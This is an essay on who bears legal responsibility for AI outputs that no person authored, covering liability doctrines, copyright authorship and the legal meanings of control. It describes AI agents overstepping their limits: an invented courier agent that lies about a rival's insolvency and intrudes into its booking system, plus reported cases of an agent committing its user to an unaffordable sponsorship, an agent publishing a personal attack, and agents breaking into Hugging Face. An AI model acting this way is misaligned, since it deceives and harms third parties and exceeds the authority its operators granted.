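# Control without authorship: responsibility for AI outputs that no person created

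## The idea of answering for what one controls but did not create

People mostly answer for their own acts, but the law has long made exceptions. An employer pays when its driver runs someone over on the job, and in many places a dog's owner pays when it bites, although neither chose the act that did the harm. Both the employer and the dog owner have control, meaning the power to direct, limit or stop something. Lawyers and philosophers now ask whether the same reasoning applies to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which can write sentences or take actions that no person wrote, chose or expected.

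Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, compares ordinary software to a vending machine, because a programmer has fixed in advance what happens when someone inserts a coin and presses a button. A spam filter built with machine learning instead derives its own rules from examples of wanted and unwanted mail, so neither its maker nor its owner decided beforehand how it would sort the next message. An *AI agent* goes further. It carries out tasks in several steps and can act on other systems, for instance by sending mail, making payments or running other programs. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), the user sets the goal and the agent works out the means. Here, an *output* is anything an AI system produces, whether a statement or an action through other software.

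### The parties and an example

Several parties play a part in any output. The *developer* trains or builds the AI system. The *deployer* puts it to use for its own purposes. The *user* gives it instructions or reads its answers, and may be an employee of the deployer or a member of the public. The *operator* runs the system and can set its limits or stop it, and may be the developer, the deployer or both. These terms vary. The European Union's AI Act calls the developer a "provider", and Reed and colleagues use "deployer" only for a firm in the middle of the chain that adapts a model for others. Their main point, that nobody in the chain sees the whole of it, holds whichever terms are used. A developer knows how its model tends to fail but not what customers will do with it, and the customers, who know their own business, may never hear of the failures.

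In an invented case, a courier company runs an agent built on another firm's model. The company tells the agent to win back a customer who has switched to a rival. The agent writes to the customer, falsely, that the rival is insolvent, and then enters the rival's booking system without permission. Nobody asked for either act, but they cost the rival $200,000.

The firm that built the model is the developer. The courier company is the deployer, and it is also the operator because it can restrict the agent's permissions or switch it off. The employee who typed the instruction is the user. The rival was not involved and wants its money back.

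### Why the rival cannot sue the agent

A defendant must have *legal personality*, the capacity to hold rights, owe duties and be sued. Human beings have it, and so do companies, because legislators decided that they should. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025), a survey of the law on AI, found that AI is classed as an object, like a car or a dog, everywhere the law has settled the question. When an object does damage, the claim is made against a person connected with it. Some cases are named after objects, such as *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828). The casks were named so that the court could decide who was entitled to them while the owner was absent or unknown, not because they were thought responsible for anything.

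Mukherjee and Chang's *Operational Agency* (2026) cites a 2022 decision in which a US federal appeals court refused to accept an AI system as the inventor on a patent because only a natural person can be one. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists laws denying AI personhood in Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024), and a similar bill that passed Oklahoma's House of Representatives by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. For England and Wales, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers, addressed the question in a non-binding statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the statement concludes that an AI system has no legal personality and so cannot itself be liable for the harm its use causes.

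Legislators could change this by making AI agents legal persons. The case for doing so is strongest where no owner is in reach. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) gives the examples of an owner who dies while the agent keeps running and one who hides behind anonymous shell companies. But a new legal person is only worth suing if it has money. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), treats AI personhood as a grant of limited liability. He points out that owners could create such entities at almost no cost and spread their activity over many of them, each with little capital. In the courier case, the company could house its agent in such an entity, and the rival would win a judgment that the entity had no money to pay. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, object more broadly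 that personhood for the most advanced systems would be both unjustified and disastrous. Alexander and colleagues are more open to it for some future systems, though they too think that classifying AI systems as objects is adequate for the systems of 2025.

### The ordinary grounds of liability

The rival therefore needs a human or corporate defendant, and a reason why that defendant should pay. The law offers four main ones.

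*Negligence* is liability for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care. The rival would have to show that the courier company owed it a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would have, and so caused a foreseeable kind of loss.

*Strict liability* does not require proof of intent or carelessness. Legislators and courts reserve it for particular situations, and one old example is keeping certain animals.

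*Product liability* makes the manufacturer or seller of a defective product answer for the harm the defect causes, often without proof of carelessness. In the United States, it is uncertain whether AI is a product. Mukherjee and Chang report that courts there have often refused to treat software as one, reasoning that it supplies information and ideas, and that claimants have had to sue for negligence instead. In May 2025, however, a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss a product liability claim against the chatbot company Character Technologies, distinguishing the chatbot's design from the content it wrote.

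*Vicarious liability* is one party's liability for a wrong that another committed, as when an employer answers for an employee. In English law, it does not make the courier company liable for what the AI agent itself did. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, as Mishcon de Reya explains, holds that a party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is itself liable, and the agent is not a legal person. The company could still be vicariously liable for an employee who used the agent carelessly. English law also recognises a small class of *non-delegable duties*, such as an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work or a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. Whoever owes such a duty is likely to be liable when AI causes the harm that the duty was meant to prevent, even if they took care in deciding to let the AI do the work. These duties protect people such as staff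 and patients, and are unlikely to extend to a business competitor.

### The argument from control

None of these grounds fits the rival's claim without some strain. The idea that an operator should answer because it had control can be set out in four steps:

1. No person originated this output.
2. Responsibility can rest on control and does not need authorship.
3. The operator had control.
4. So the operator answers for the output.

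In step 2, *authorship* means being the source of the content of a statement or act, as opposed to owning or running what produced it. Nobody at the courier company composed the false sentence about insolvency or decided to enter the booking system. But the company gave the agent its goal, mailbox and internet access, and could have withheld any of them. Under this argument, that control is enough to make the company responsible, and the rival need not find anybody who wanted the letter sent.

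The argument also explains why the operator is the natural party to hold responsible and the developer usually is not. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for downstream harm they could not foresee. If a developer ran the agent itself, it would also be an operator, and step 3 would apply to it directly.

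The argument does not yet justify the move from step 2, that control *can* be enough, to step 4, that it *is* enough in this case. It needs a rule that makes the controller answer for this kind of harm. Such rules exist for harm done by employees and some animals, but someone still has to show that one exists, or should exist, for AI agents. "Answers for" is also ambiguous, since it may mean paying compensation, accepting blame or going to prison. A rule that is fair when the controller must pay compensation may be quite unfair when the controller faces prison, because most serious crimes have a *fault element*, the intent, knowledge or recklessness that a prosecutor must prove.

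Step 1 matters less to the argument than its position suggests. If control is enough to make someone answerable and the operator had it, the operator is answerable whether or not anyone wrote the output. Step 1 only explains why the usual search for an author finds no one.

That matters because a defendant would most like to borrow step 1. "No person originated this output" fairly describes the courier case, but it could also be used as an excuse. Air Canada tried a version of that excuse after its chatbot promised a passenger a discount that the airline would not honour. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, recalls that the airline called the chatbot a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and that the Canadian tribunal sided with the passenger. Schneier also welcomes a German ruling of June 2026 that made Google liable for its AI search summaries. He worries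 that if faulty AI were an excuse, a company that replaced its human writers, lawyers or doctors with AI would escape liability for mistakes as well as save on wages.

Lawyers use the term *autonomy defence* for the claim that the AI system, not the defendant, caused the harm by acting on its own. Some legislators are trying to rule it out in advance. Evans (2025), in *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*, describes a bill that would in effect outlaw "it wasn't me, the AI did it" as a defence. James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reports on a bill that would stop people from using AI to shield themselves from criminal liability.

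The defence is harder to dismiss when several parties can each raise it. Mukherjee and Chang imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent sets up subordinate agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user gave a general, lawful instruction, and the developer sold a general-purpose tool with many innocent uses. Each can say that, because the agent acted autonomously, they neither intended nor foresaw the copying, and the agents cannot be defendants. Mukherjee and Chang want courts to look past the AI system to the human choices that shaped it. This comes close to the argument from control, but their method is to collect evidence of fault.

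### The responsibility gap

The argument is meant to solve a problem that the philosopher Andreas Matthias named in 2004 in *The responsibility gap*, a paper on machines that learn. Matthias starts from the principle that a person is responsible only for what she controls, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between courses of action. For ordinary machines, this principle clearly divides responsibility between the operator and the manufacturer. The operating manual specifies what the machine will do, which transfers control to the operator. She is responsible if she burns down her house with a candle, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because no one expects a candle to explode.

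Learning machines upset the division. One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings after installation. A system that learns by trial and error has to make some mistakes, so the mistakes were not a sign of bad engineering. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to be justly held responsible for them. He argues that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face a *responsibility gap*.

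Matthias agrees with the defender of the four-step argument that control matters, but he rejects step 3 because he denies that anyone has control. His standard for control is demanding, since it requires the ability to predict and steer the particular thing the machine did. In a footnote he allows that the lift manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning of their dangers. A company that can choose an agent's permissions and switch it off has a good deal of control in a weaker sense, and the four-step argument works only if that is enough. Matthias also treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of the paper, which makes the gap look wider than it is in law, where strict liability already makes people pay for events they could not have steered.

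Reed and colleagues restate the problem for today's agents. Regulators hold firms responsible on the assumption that their staff can foresee risks and put controls in place, and autonomous AI makes both harder. They argue that treating the agent like an employee only partly helps, because it does not reach decisions the way a person does, may tolerate risks that the firm would not, and may explain its reasoning in ways unrelated to the truth. It may even break out of the limits placed on it, as in the agent intrusions of 2026. They propose that the regulated firm remain primarily responsible, and that developers and other suppliers share responsibility according to what they contributed, knew and could have prevented.

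Scholars disagree about how serious the gap is. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) sorts the literature into "fatalists", who think that nothing can close the gap, and "deflationists", who think that existing institutions can absorb any remaining uncertainty. Herbosch is close to the deflationists. He argues that AI mostly resembles traditional products, and that its problems of proof resemble those in medical malpractice, where it is often unclear whether better treatment would have saved the patient. Courts have found ways to handle those cases, so he would adjust tort law (the law of civil wrongs) only in places.

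Much depends on what a defendant has to foresee. The courier company could hardly have predicted this letter to this customer, but it could easily have predicted that an agent with a mailbox and orders to win back business might write something untrue about a competitor. If foreseeing the general kind of harm is enough, ordinary negligence covers a large part of the supposed gap, and the rival can recover by showing that the company took too few precautions. The hard case is when the company tested the agent properly and restricted it sensibly, and the letter still went out. Matthias writes that when an accident is no one's fault, such as the loss of a remotely driven Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, society blames nobody and bears the cost collectively. Under the argument from control, the courier company would instead pay the 200,000 dollars.

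## Authorship: who counts as the source of an output

The argument from control begins with the claim that no person originated the output. Whether that is true depends on what counts as originating something. Courts have considered this question most closely in copyright law, where the author of a picture or text normally owns the rights in it.

### Thaler's picture

In 2019 Stephen Thaler, the computer scientist who lost the 2022 patent case, applied to the US Copyright Office to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, an image that his "Creativity Machine" had generated. He named the machine as the author and himself as the owner, and described the work as "Created autonomously by machine". The Office refused, and the dispute reached the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the court held that every copyrightable work must have a human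 author.

The US Copyright Act never defines "author", so the judges inferred the meaning from the rest of the statute. Copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, widows, widowers and children inherit some of the rights, a transfer needs the owner's signature, and joint authors must intend to merge their contributions. Machines have no lifespans, heirs, signatures or intentions, and the Act treats them as tools that people own and repair. The judges did not treat any single feature as essential, since married women in the nineteenth century were authors even though they often could not own property.

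The court also looked at what Congress would have understood by "author" in the 1970s. A national commission of that period compared the computer to a camera or a typewriter, an "inert instrument" capable of "doing only what it is directed to do". The court used the comparison only as evidence of what Congress meant, though it is a poor description of an agent that makes up a claim that a rival is insolvent.

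The ruling supports the argument from control less than it may seem to. The judges relied on Thaler's own application for the claim that no person was behind the picture, and did not investigate how it was made. He later argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, but the court would not consider this because he had not argued it before the Copyright Office. *Thaler* therefore settles that a machine cannot be an author under the Act, but not whether a person who uses one can be. Wolters Kluwer's commentary *Thaler v. Perlmutter* welcomes the result but expects it to have little practical effect.

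The D.C. Circuit refused to rehear the case, and Thaler petitioned the Supreme Court. Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* that the justices denied his petition without comment on 2 March 2026. Morgan Lewis (2026) notes in *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* that the justices can still take up human authorship in a later case.

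### How much control makes an author

Most people who use AI give a system instructions and get something back, which is the position Thaler claimed too late. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) concludes that, with the systems generally available in January 2025, prompts alone did not give users enough control to make them authors.

To illustrate this, the Office prompted Google's Gemini for a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe, with a long list of photographic instructions. The image included the cat, the glasses and the pipe, but not the highly detailed wood the Office had asked for. Gemini determined the breed, pose and facial expression, and added a human hand holding the newspaper. Running the same prompt again produced a very different cat. In the Office's view, the user supplied an idea and the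 system determined its expression, which is the only part copyright protects.

Revising a prompt does not make the user an author. The US Copyright Office compares it to another roll of the dice, which gives the user more images to choose from but no more control over any of them. Selecting the best image is not authorship either. The law professor Daniel Gervais told the Office that someone who walks into a gallery wanting an elephant at sunset, and finds one, has not painted it. In 1951, however, a US appeals court suggested that an engraver startled by a clap of thunder could adopt the resulting slip as his own work. The Office declined to extend that idea, known as authorship by adoption, to AI images.

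Unpredictable results do not stop someone from being an author. Jackson Pollock did not know exactly where the paint would land, but he chose the colours and the layers and threw the paint himself. The Office disqualifies the AI user on other grounds, drawn from cases about people who hire others. In one, a man who told a printer in detail how to redraw a set of maps was the author, because the printer only carried out his directions mechanically. In another, an organisation that commissioned a sculpture did not become an author by giving the sculptor detailed suggestions. The Office thinks an AI user has a weaker claim to authorship than that organisation, since a client can at least oversee and understand what a human artist is doing.

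People become authors of an output to the extent that their own expression survives in it. The artist Kris Kashtanova fed a hand-drawn mask with roses into an AI system and received a US copyright registration covering the parts of the drawing still visible in the result. Someone who edits an image region by region may also qualify. Other countries apply different standards. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court held that a user was the author of an image made with Stable Diffusion, citing more than 150 prompts and the user's later adjustments. Under the US Copyright Office's reasoning, the prompts would have counted for little, so the two authorities could agree on how an image was made and still disagree about whether a person originated it.

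In the courier case, the employee told the agent to win back a customer, which is far vaguer than the cat prompt. By the Office's standard, neither that employee nor anyone else at the company is the author of the false letter, and the claim that no person originated it is true. But that standard exists to decide who deserves exclusive rights, and nothing yet shows that it is the right one for deciding who pays.

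### Authors who created nothing

Copyright law sometimes names an author who made no creative choice. Under the US rule on *work made for hire*, an employer is "considered the author" of what its staff create for it, so a newspaper company owns its reporters' articles from the start. Thaler also relied on this rule, treating the Creativity Machine as his employee. The D.C. Circuit replied that the rule passes rights from a human creator to an employer, so there are no rights to pass without a human creator. The judges emphasized that Congress wrote that the employer is "considered" the author, not that the employer *is* the author.

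Section 9(3) of the UK's *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* covers literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works that a computer generates without a human author. It treats whoever made the arrangements necessary for the work's creation as the author. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published in March 2026, says that this will usually be the person who typed the prompt when the work comes from a general-purpose AI system. Someone whose prompt did not make them an author under US law could therefore be one in the UK, though the protection lasts 50 years instead of the usual life of the author plus 70.

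Section 9(3) applies only to original works, and since it was drafted, judges have come to require that an original work express its author's own creative choices. It is hard to see how a work without a human author could do that. The UK Government thinks a court would still try to give the provision some effect, but cannot say how. Having found little evidence that anybody uses the provision, the Government proposes to repeal it. In its online survey, 78% of those who answered the question did not want to keep the protection. The subsection was still in the statute in June 2026. In October the chair of a parliamentary committee complained in the letter *AI and copyright* (House of Commons, 2026) that ministers had not yet said what regulatory action they would take in this area.

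Despite its problems, section 9(3) is the closest copyright law comes to the argument from control. Parliament accepted that a work might have no human author and treated the person who arranged for its creation as the author. But Parliament was assigning a benefit. Charging the wrong company $200,000 is a more serious mistake than giving the wrong person the copyright in a weather map, so liability needs a stronger justification than the convenience of having someone to hold the rights.

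### Who "makes" a false statement

US securities law offers a test of authorship for harmful statements. Rule 10b-5, the main rule against securities fraud, forbids anyone to "make" an untrue statement of a material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the Supreme Court had to decide who makes a statement when one company drafts it and another issues it.

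Janus Investment Fund, a set of mutual funds, issued prospectuses suggesting that it would discourage market timing, a kind of rapid trading that costs long-term investors money. Investors sued, alleging that the funds' adviser, Janus Capital Management, secretly allowed it. The adviser ran the funds day to day and had helped write the prospectuses, but the funds were a separate legal entity. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the maker of a statement is "the person or entity with ultimate authority over the statement", including its content and whether and how to communicate it. Janus Investment Fund had that authority. The majority compared the adviser to a speechwriter, who may draft every word of a speech that still belongs to the politician who delivers it. The distinction between making a statement and helping to write it mattered because private investors cannot use this rule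 to sue those who merely assist a fraud.

Eight years later, *Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019) limited the effect of *Janus* on claimants. Francis Lorenzo, an investment banker, emailed prospective investors that a company had $10 million in confirmed assets. He knew that the company had recently put its total assets at less than $400,000. His boss had supplied the content and told him to send it, so under *Janus* the boss was the maker. The Supreme Court still held Lorenzo liable under the parts of the rule that prohibit fraudulent schemes and practices, because he had knowingly sent the falsehoods with intent to defraud. Justice Thomas, who had written *Janus*, dissented, arguing that the decision left it a dead letter. The majority replied that *Janus* would still protect someone who neither made a false statement nor spread it.

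Neither case involved AI, but *Janus* transfers to it quite easily. The courier company's agent is in the position of the speechwriter. The company decided that the agent could write to customers in its name and could have required someone to approve each letter, so the company has the better claim to be the maker. The firm that built the model had no say over whether this letter went out. A politician reads the speech, whereas nobody at the courier company read the letter, and that difference may matter. The *Janus* test depends on who has authority, and the Court did not have to decide what happens when nobody exercises it. *Lorenzo* would cover an employee who did read the letter, knew it was false and sent it anyway, at least if it were a fraud on investors. Being the maker is not enough for liability under Rule 10b-5, because the claimant must also prove fault. Courts use other tests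 in defamation and free-speech cases.

### Control inside authorship

Several of these rules use control to decide authorship, although the argument from control treats the two as separate. The U.S. Copyright Office denies authorship to people who write prompts because they lack control. The *Janus* majority defined the maker of a statement as whoever has ultimate authority over it. Section 9(3) treats as the author whoever arranged for the work to exist, which is a looser kind of control.

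A defendant could use this against the rival, arguing that the courier company is responsible for the letter only if it controlled it, and that controlling it would make the company its author. The company could not then be responsible for a letter that nobody originated.

Distinguishing two kinds of control resolves the problem. The courier company did not choose the sentence about insolvency, but it did choose to run an agent and to send its letters unread. The Copyright Office is concerned with control over the expression itself, and the company had almost none. The argument from control requires only control over running the system and releasing what it produces. The difference is hard to see in *Janus* because a board that approves a prospectus has both kinds of control, whereas the operator of an AI agent can have the second without the first. The argument is therefore consistent, but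 its defenders cannot rely on the persuasive force of authorship to justify making the operator pay.

Cohen Ganot (2025), in *Scientific Muse and Misuse*, argues that control is the basis of both copyright authorship and liability, so the question of who the author is becomes "Who exercises control over the final work?" She treats copyright as the positive form of control, consisting of exclusive rights, and liability as the negative form, consisting of duties to prevent harm. She applies this to scientific publishing, arguing that those who enjoy the exclusive rights in a paper should generally bear liability for misconduct in it. She rejects AI systems as authors, but thinks an AI company or developer might deserve recognition as a co-author when its system's outputs contribute substantially to the research, and should then share the liability.

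Requiring whoever takes the benefit to take the burden seems fair, but as a general rule for AI outputs it would be easy to avoid. OpenAI told the UK Government that repealing section 9(3) would not affect it because it does "not claim copyright over generated outputs". If liability followed the rights, a developer could escape it by giving up rights it did not want. Cohen Ganot does not claim that people without rights escape liability, and the link between rights and liability is a better reason to hold authors responsible than to excuse everyone else.

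Mukherjee and Chang (2026) raise a more basic doubt in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*. They argue that with recent agents it is often impossible in practice to trace a given element of an output to the human or the machine. They accept that the roles stay clear with a simple image generator, because the user always prompts and selects and the system always draws. But an agent that researches a report judges which sources are credible, weighs the conflicts between them and settles the structure, while the user decides what the report is for. In their example, an agent asked for a climate report shifts the focus from the cost of cutting emissions to the ethics of adapting to warming, because that is where it finds the newer scholarship, and the user then continues from there.

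Mukherjee and Chang's remedy, which they call *functional equivalence*, is to stop looking for an output's origins once reasonable record-keeping has failed to reveal them. Courts would then treat human and AI contributions the same when allocating rights and responsibility. In copyright, the person who orchestrated the work would own it. In tort, strict liability or no-fault schemes would replace the search for whoever caused the harm. Mukherjee and Chang present this as a practical default and do not suggest that machines are the moral equals of people.

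If they are right, the claim that no person originated the output is often too strong, and it is more accurate to say that nobody can tell how much of it a person originated. The argument from control still holds, because it never depended much on the original claim. The problem is probably worse for long documents that a person and an agent revise together than for a single harmful act. The courier company's records would show that the instruction didn't mention insolvency and that the sentence first appeared in the agent's draft. No record could show how far the pressure in the instruction led to the lie, but that is a question about causation more than authorship.

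### Developers as part authors

The author of an output could also be the program's developer, rather than the person giving instructions. Cohen Ganot recalls that in the 1980s the law professor Pamela Samuelson listed the developer among the candidates. That option has become more plausible, because developers of large models now write down what character they want a model to have and train the model towards it. On this view, someone who works for the developer did originate the output, at least in part.

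Few manufacturers have described how they want a product to express itself in as much detail as OpenAI and Anthropic have. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, first published in 2024 and revised several times since, describes how the company's models should behave. It ranks OpenAI's own rules above instructions from businesses that build on the models, and those above the user's. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. In it, the company sets out values and character traits at length, and generally favors cultivating good judgment over laying down strict rules. Anthropic explained that it uses the text at several stages of training, and that Claude itself uses it to produce training material, including sample conversations and rankings of possible answers.

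The objection has some political support. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, and that the law "does not target those who actually create and shape the systems".

The usual reply is that shaping a disposition differs from choosing an act. A teacher may form a pupil's manners and prose style without authoring the letters the pupil later writes. Copyright law supports this reply because it does not protect style or general ideas. The Copyright Office's finding about prompts also applies even more strongly to a document that the developer finished before the user typed anything. Both companies admit, too, that training does not fully achieve what the documents describe. In the courier case, the developer might even rely on its document as a defence.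 Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should not deceive third parties on behalf of the people it works for. If the courier's agent ran on Claude, the false letter would be something Anthropic had trained it not to write.

The reply is convincing for broad traits such as honesty or politeness, but it weakens as the trait becomes more specific. If a developer trained a model to disparage a particular competitor whenever a customer mentioned it, the developer would have chosen everything about the content except the exact words. Something close to this happened in May 2025, when the chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about unrelated subjects. Its developer, xAI, said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the chatbot's standing instructions, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. That person originated the answers in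 a fairly ordinary sense, despite not writing them.

Behaviour documents are therefore weak evidence that a developer is the author of a particular output, unless the output closely follows something specific in them. They are better evidence of what the developer expected and tried to prevent, which is relevant to negligence.

### Blame without credit

Somebody may deserve blame for an output even if nobody qualifies as its author. Porsdam Mann, Earp, Nyholm and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry*, argue that people who use AI to write can be fully to blame for a bad text while deserving little credit for a good one, because credit and blame have different conditions. Credit for an essay depends on skill and effort, and a user who typed one line supplied little of either. Blame requires neither, so a doctor who publishes an AI-written leaflet without checking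 the doses is at fault for not checking, even if nobody counts as the leaflet's author.

Public opinion partly fits this pattern. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI-generated content*, ran an experiment with 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. Participants judged someone who had produced a helpful or harmful text with a standard language model, with a model fine-tuned on that person's own earlier writing, or without AI. They generally gave users of the personalised model more credit for good results, presumably because those users had contributed more to the text. The type of model made no significant difference to blame for harmful results, with a partial exception among the Chinese participants. The experiment measures opinion, which may be mistaken, but it suggests that credit depends more than blame on how much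 a person contributed.

The asymmetry fits badly with Cohen Ganot's pairing of rights and liability, but it explains why a defendant gains little by citing *Thaler*. A publisher can be liable for an AI text even if the text has no author under copyright law.

But it does not close every gap. In these examples, people are blamed for what they did with the text, such as publishing it unchecked or sending it knowing it was false. If the courier company took every sensible precaution, nobody there did anything like that, and the rival's claim would have to rest on control alone.

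## Control: the different things the law means by it

If the rival's claim rests on control alone, it matters a great deal whether the courier company had control. The company would probably deny it, because nobody there saw the letter or knew about the intrusion, and the rival would point to the agent's permissions and the off switch. Both sides are right about the facts, but they mean different things by "control".

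### Four kinds of control

Lawyers use "control" to mean at least four different powers, not counting special uses such as "control person" in US securities law, which means someone with power over a company's management.

*Direction* is power over how someone does a task. A householder tells an electrician where the sockets should go and leaves the wiring to him, whereas an employer may dictate the method too. Someone who gives an AI agent a goal is in the householder's position. *Acting with AI* (Yao 2026) describes how Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed on his behalf to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He could not pay it, and in the end he spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

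*Limit-setting* is the power to decide in advance what someone or something can do. A car owner who lends her keys to a drunk friend has no control over how he drives. US courts can still hold her liable for "negligent entrustment", because she could have kept the keys. Heyneman did not direct the negotiation, but he could presumably have told the agent to ask before committing money.

*Intervention* is the power to interrupt something under way. A driving instructor with a second brake pedal has this power. It is of little use to a person who does not know that anything is wrong or who has only half a second to react.

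*Risk control* is power over an activity that endangers other people, and courts usually look for it in whoever profits from the activity. The managers of a bus company have this kind of control because they decide which routes to run, how often to service the brakes and whether to run buses at all, even though they do not steer the buses and could not stop one in traffic.

Matthias's demanding standard of control requires both direction and prediction. Even if the courier company lacked both, it can still have the other three powers.

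### Control before and during the task

An agent may take hundreds of steps while its user is doing something else. It breaks the instruction into smaller goals, picks tools, runs them, looks at the results and sometimes revises the goals. As Yao points out, it can depart from what the user meant at any of these stages. A user could direct the agent closely only by approving each step, which would remove most of the reason for using one.

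People exercise most of their control before the agent acts. In the courier case, the developer's training affected how readily the model would lie in pursuit of a goal. The courier company then decided whether the agent could send mail or only save drafts, which outside systems it could reach, and how it would be monitored. Without monitoring, the power to switch the agent off is nearly useless. Someone has to set up monitoring beforehand, but it also gives people control while the agent is acting, since a person or a second program can halt it partway through.

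Another of Yao's cases shows how much these earlier choices can matter. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its contribution. The agent's operator had reportedly let it find bugs, propose fixes, answer comments and write a blog, with minimal prompts, and did not read the post before it appeared. Nobody directed the attack, but the operator had chosen to let the agent publish without review.

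Limits on an AI agent differ in how precisely they can block harm. The courier company could have blocked its agent from the rival's booking system without giving up anything it needed. But no permission setting can block only false letters. To prevent the lie, the company would have had to stop the agent from writing to customers, pay someone to read every letter, or use a second AI system to check claims about competitors, which would miss some false ones. The company therefore had much better control over the intrusion than over the letter. Even network limits can fail, though. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

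### Frontend and backend operators

*Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), by the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies set up by the European Commission, is the most careful attempt to turn risk control into a rule. The group's members disagreed at first about whether the owner or the producer should be strictly liable for a machine such as a self-driving car. The producer can prevent malfunctions most cheaply, and malfunctions will cause most accidents once people stop driving. But the owner decides when, where and why to use the car, and benefits from it. Owners would also pay for the producer's insurance through the price of the car.

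The experts dropped the category of owner and proposed that of *operator*, the person who controls the risk connected with a technology's operation and benefits from that operation. They treated control as a matter of degree, ranging from just switching a system on to determining its result. They also accepted that people have less control over the details as a system becomes more autonomous, and that whoever keeps updating the algorithms may then affect the risk more than whoever starts the machine.

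A technology can therefore have two operators. The *frontend operator* primarily decides on and benefits from its use, like the owner who takes a self-driving car shopping. The *backend operator* continuously defines its features and provides essential support, like the company that updates the car's maps and software and decides when it needs maintenance. The experts wanted strict liability to fall on whichever of the two had more control over the risk. Benefit helps to identify an operator, but they didn't use it to choose between the two because they thought it was too hard to measure.

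Under this rule, a victim such as an injured pedestrian would have to work out which company had more control before knowing whom to sue, and the companies would hold the evidence. The experts saw this uncertainty and suggested that legislators name the liable operator for each technology.

The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), a resolution asking the Commission for legislation, adopted the two operators but changed the rule so that both would be jointly and severally liable. A victim could recover the whole sum from either, and the operators would then divide it according to how much control each had. This seems the better arrangement, whatever shared liability does to each operator's incentives, because the victim is paid before the operators argue over their degrees of control. The resolution also defines control as any action that influences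 the system's operation and so the extent to which it exposes others to risk, which is so broad that it is hard to imagine an operator who would not meet it.

The rival would not have won easily under either scheme. The experts reserved strict liability for technologies that can typically cause significant harm, chiefly heavy or fast things moving in public, such as vehicles, drones and delivery robots. They noted that strict liability does not usually cover *pure economic loss*, which is financial loss without injury or property damage. The European Parliament wanted strict liability only for a list of high-risk systems. For all others, the law would presume the operator was at fault unless the operator proved otherwise. An operator could show due care by choosing a certified system, monitoring it regularly, reporting irregularities to the manufacturer and installing every update, all of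 which are ways to control a system without directing it.

The European Parliament passed the resolution by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, but it never became law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook.

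### Control after the sale

EU law does define control in one place, its rules on defective products. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI systems accessed over the internet. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link, the claimant need only show that it is likely. The court then presumes it, though the defendant can rebut the presumption.

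A manufacturer has "manufacturer's control" if it adds a component or changes the product, or authorises someone else to do so. It also has control if it can supply software updates or upgrades, itself or through another firm, even if it never supplies any.

Manufacturers have long been able to escape liability, normally by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. This defence is reasonable for a product like a kettle, which the manufacturer does not control after selling it. Under the new Directive, manufacturers lose the defence for later defects within their control that come from software, a connected digital service, a substantial modification, or the lack of an update needed for safety. In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council explain that digital technology lets manufacturers keep control after the sale, and that a manufacturer who designs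 a product with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm.

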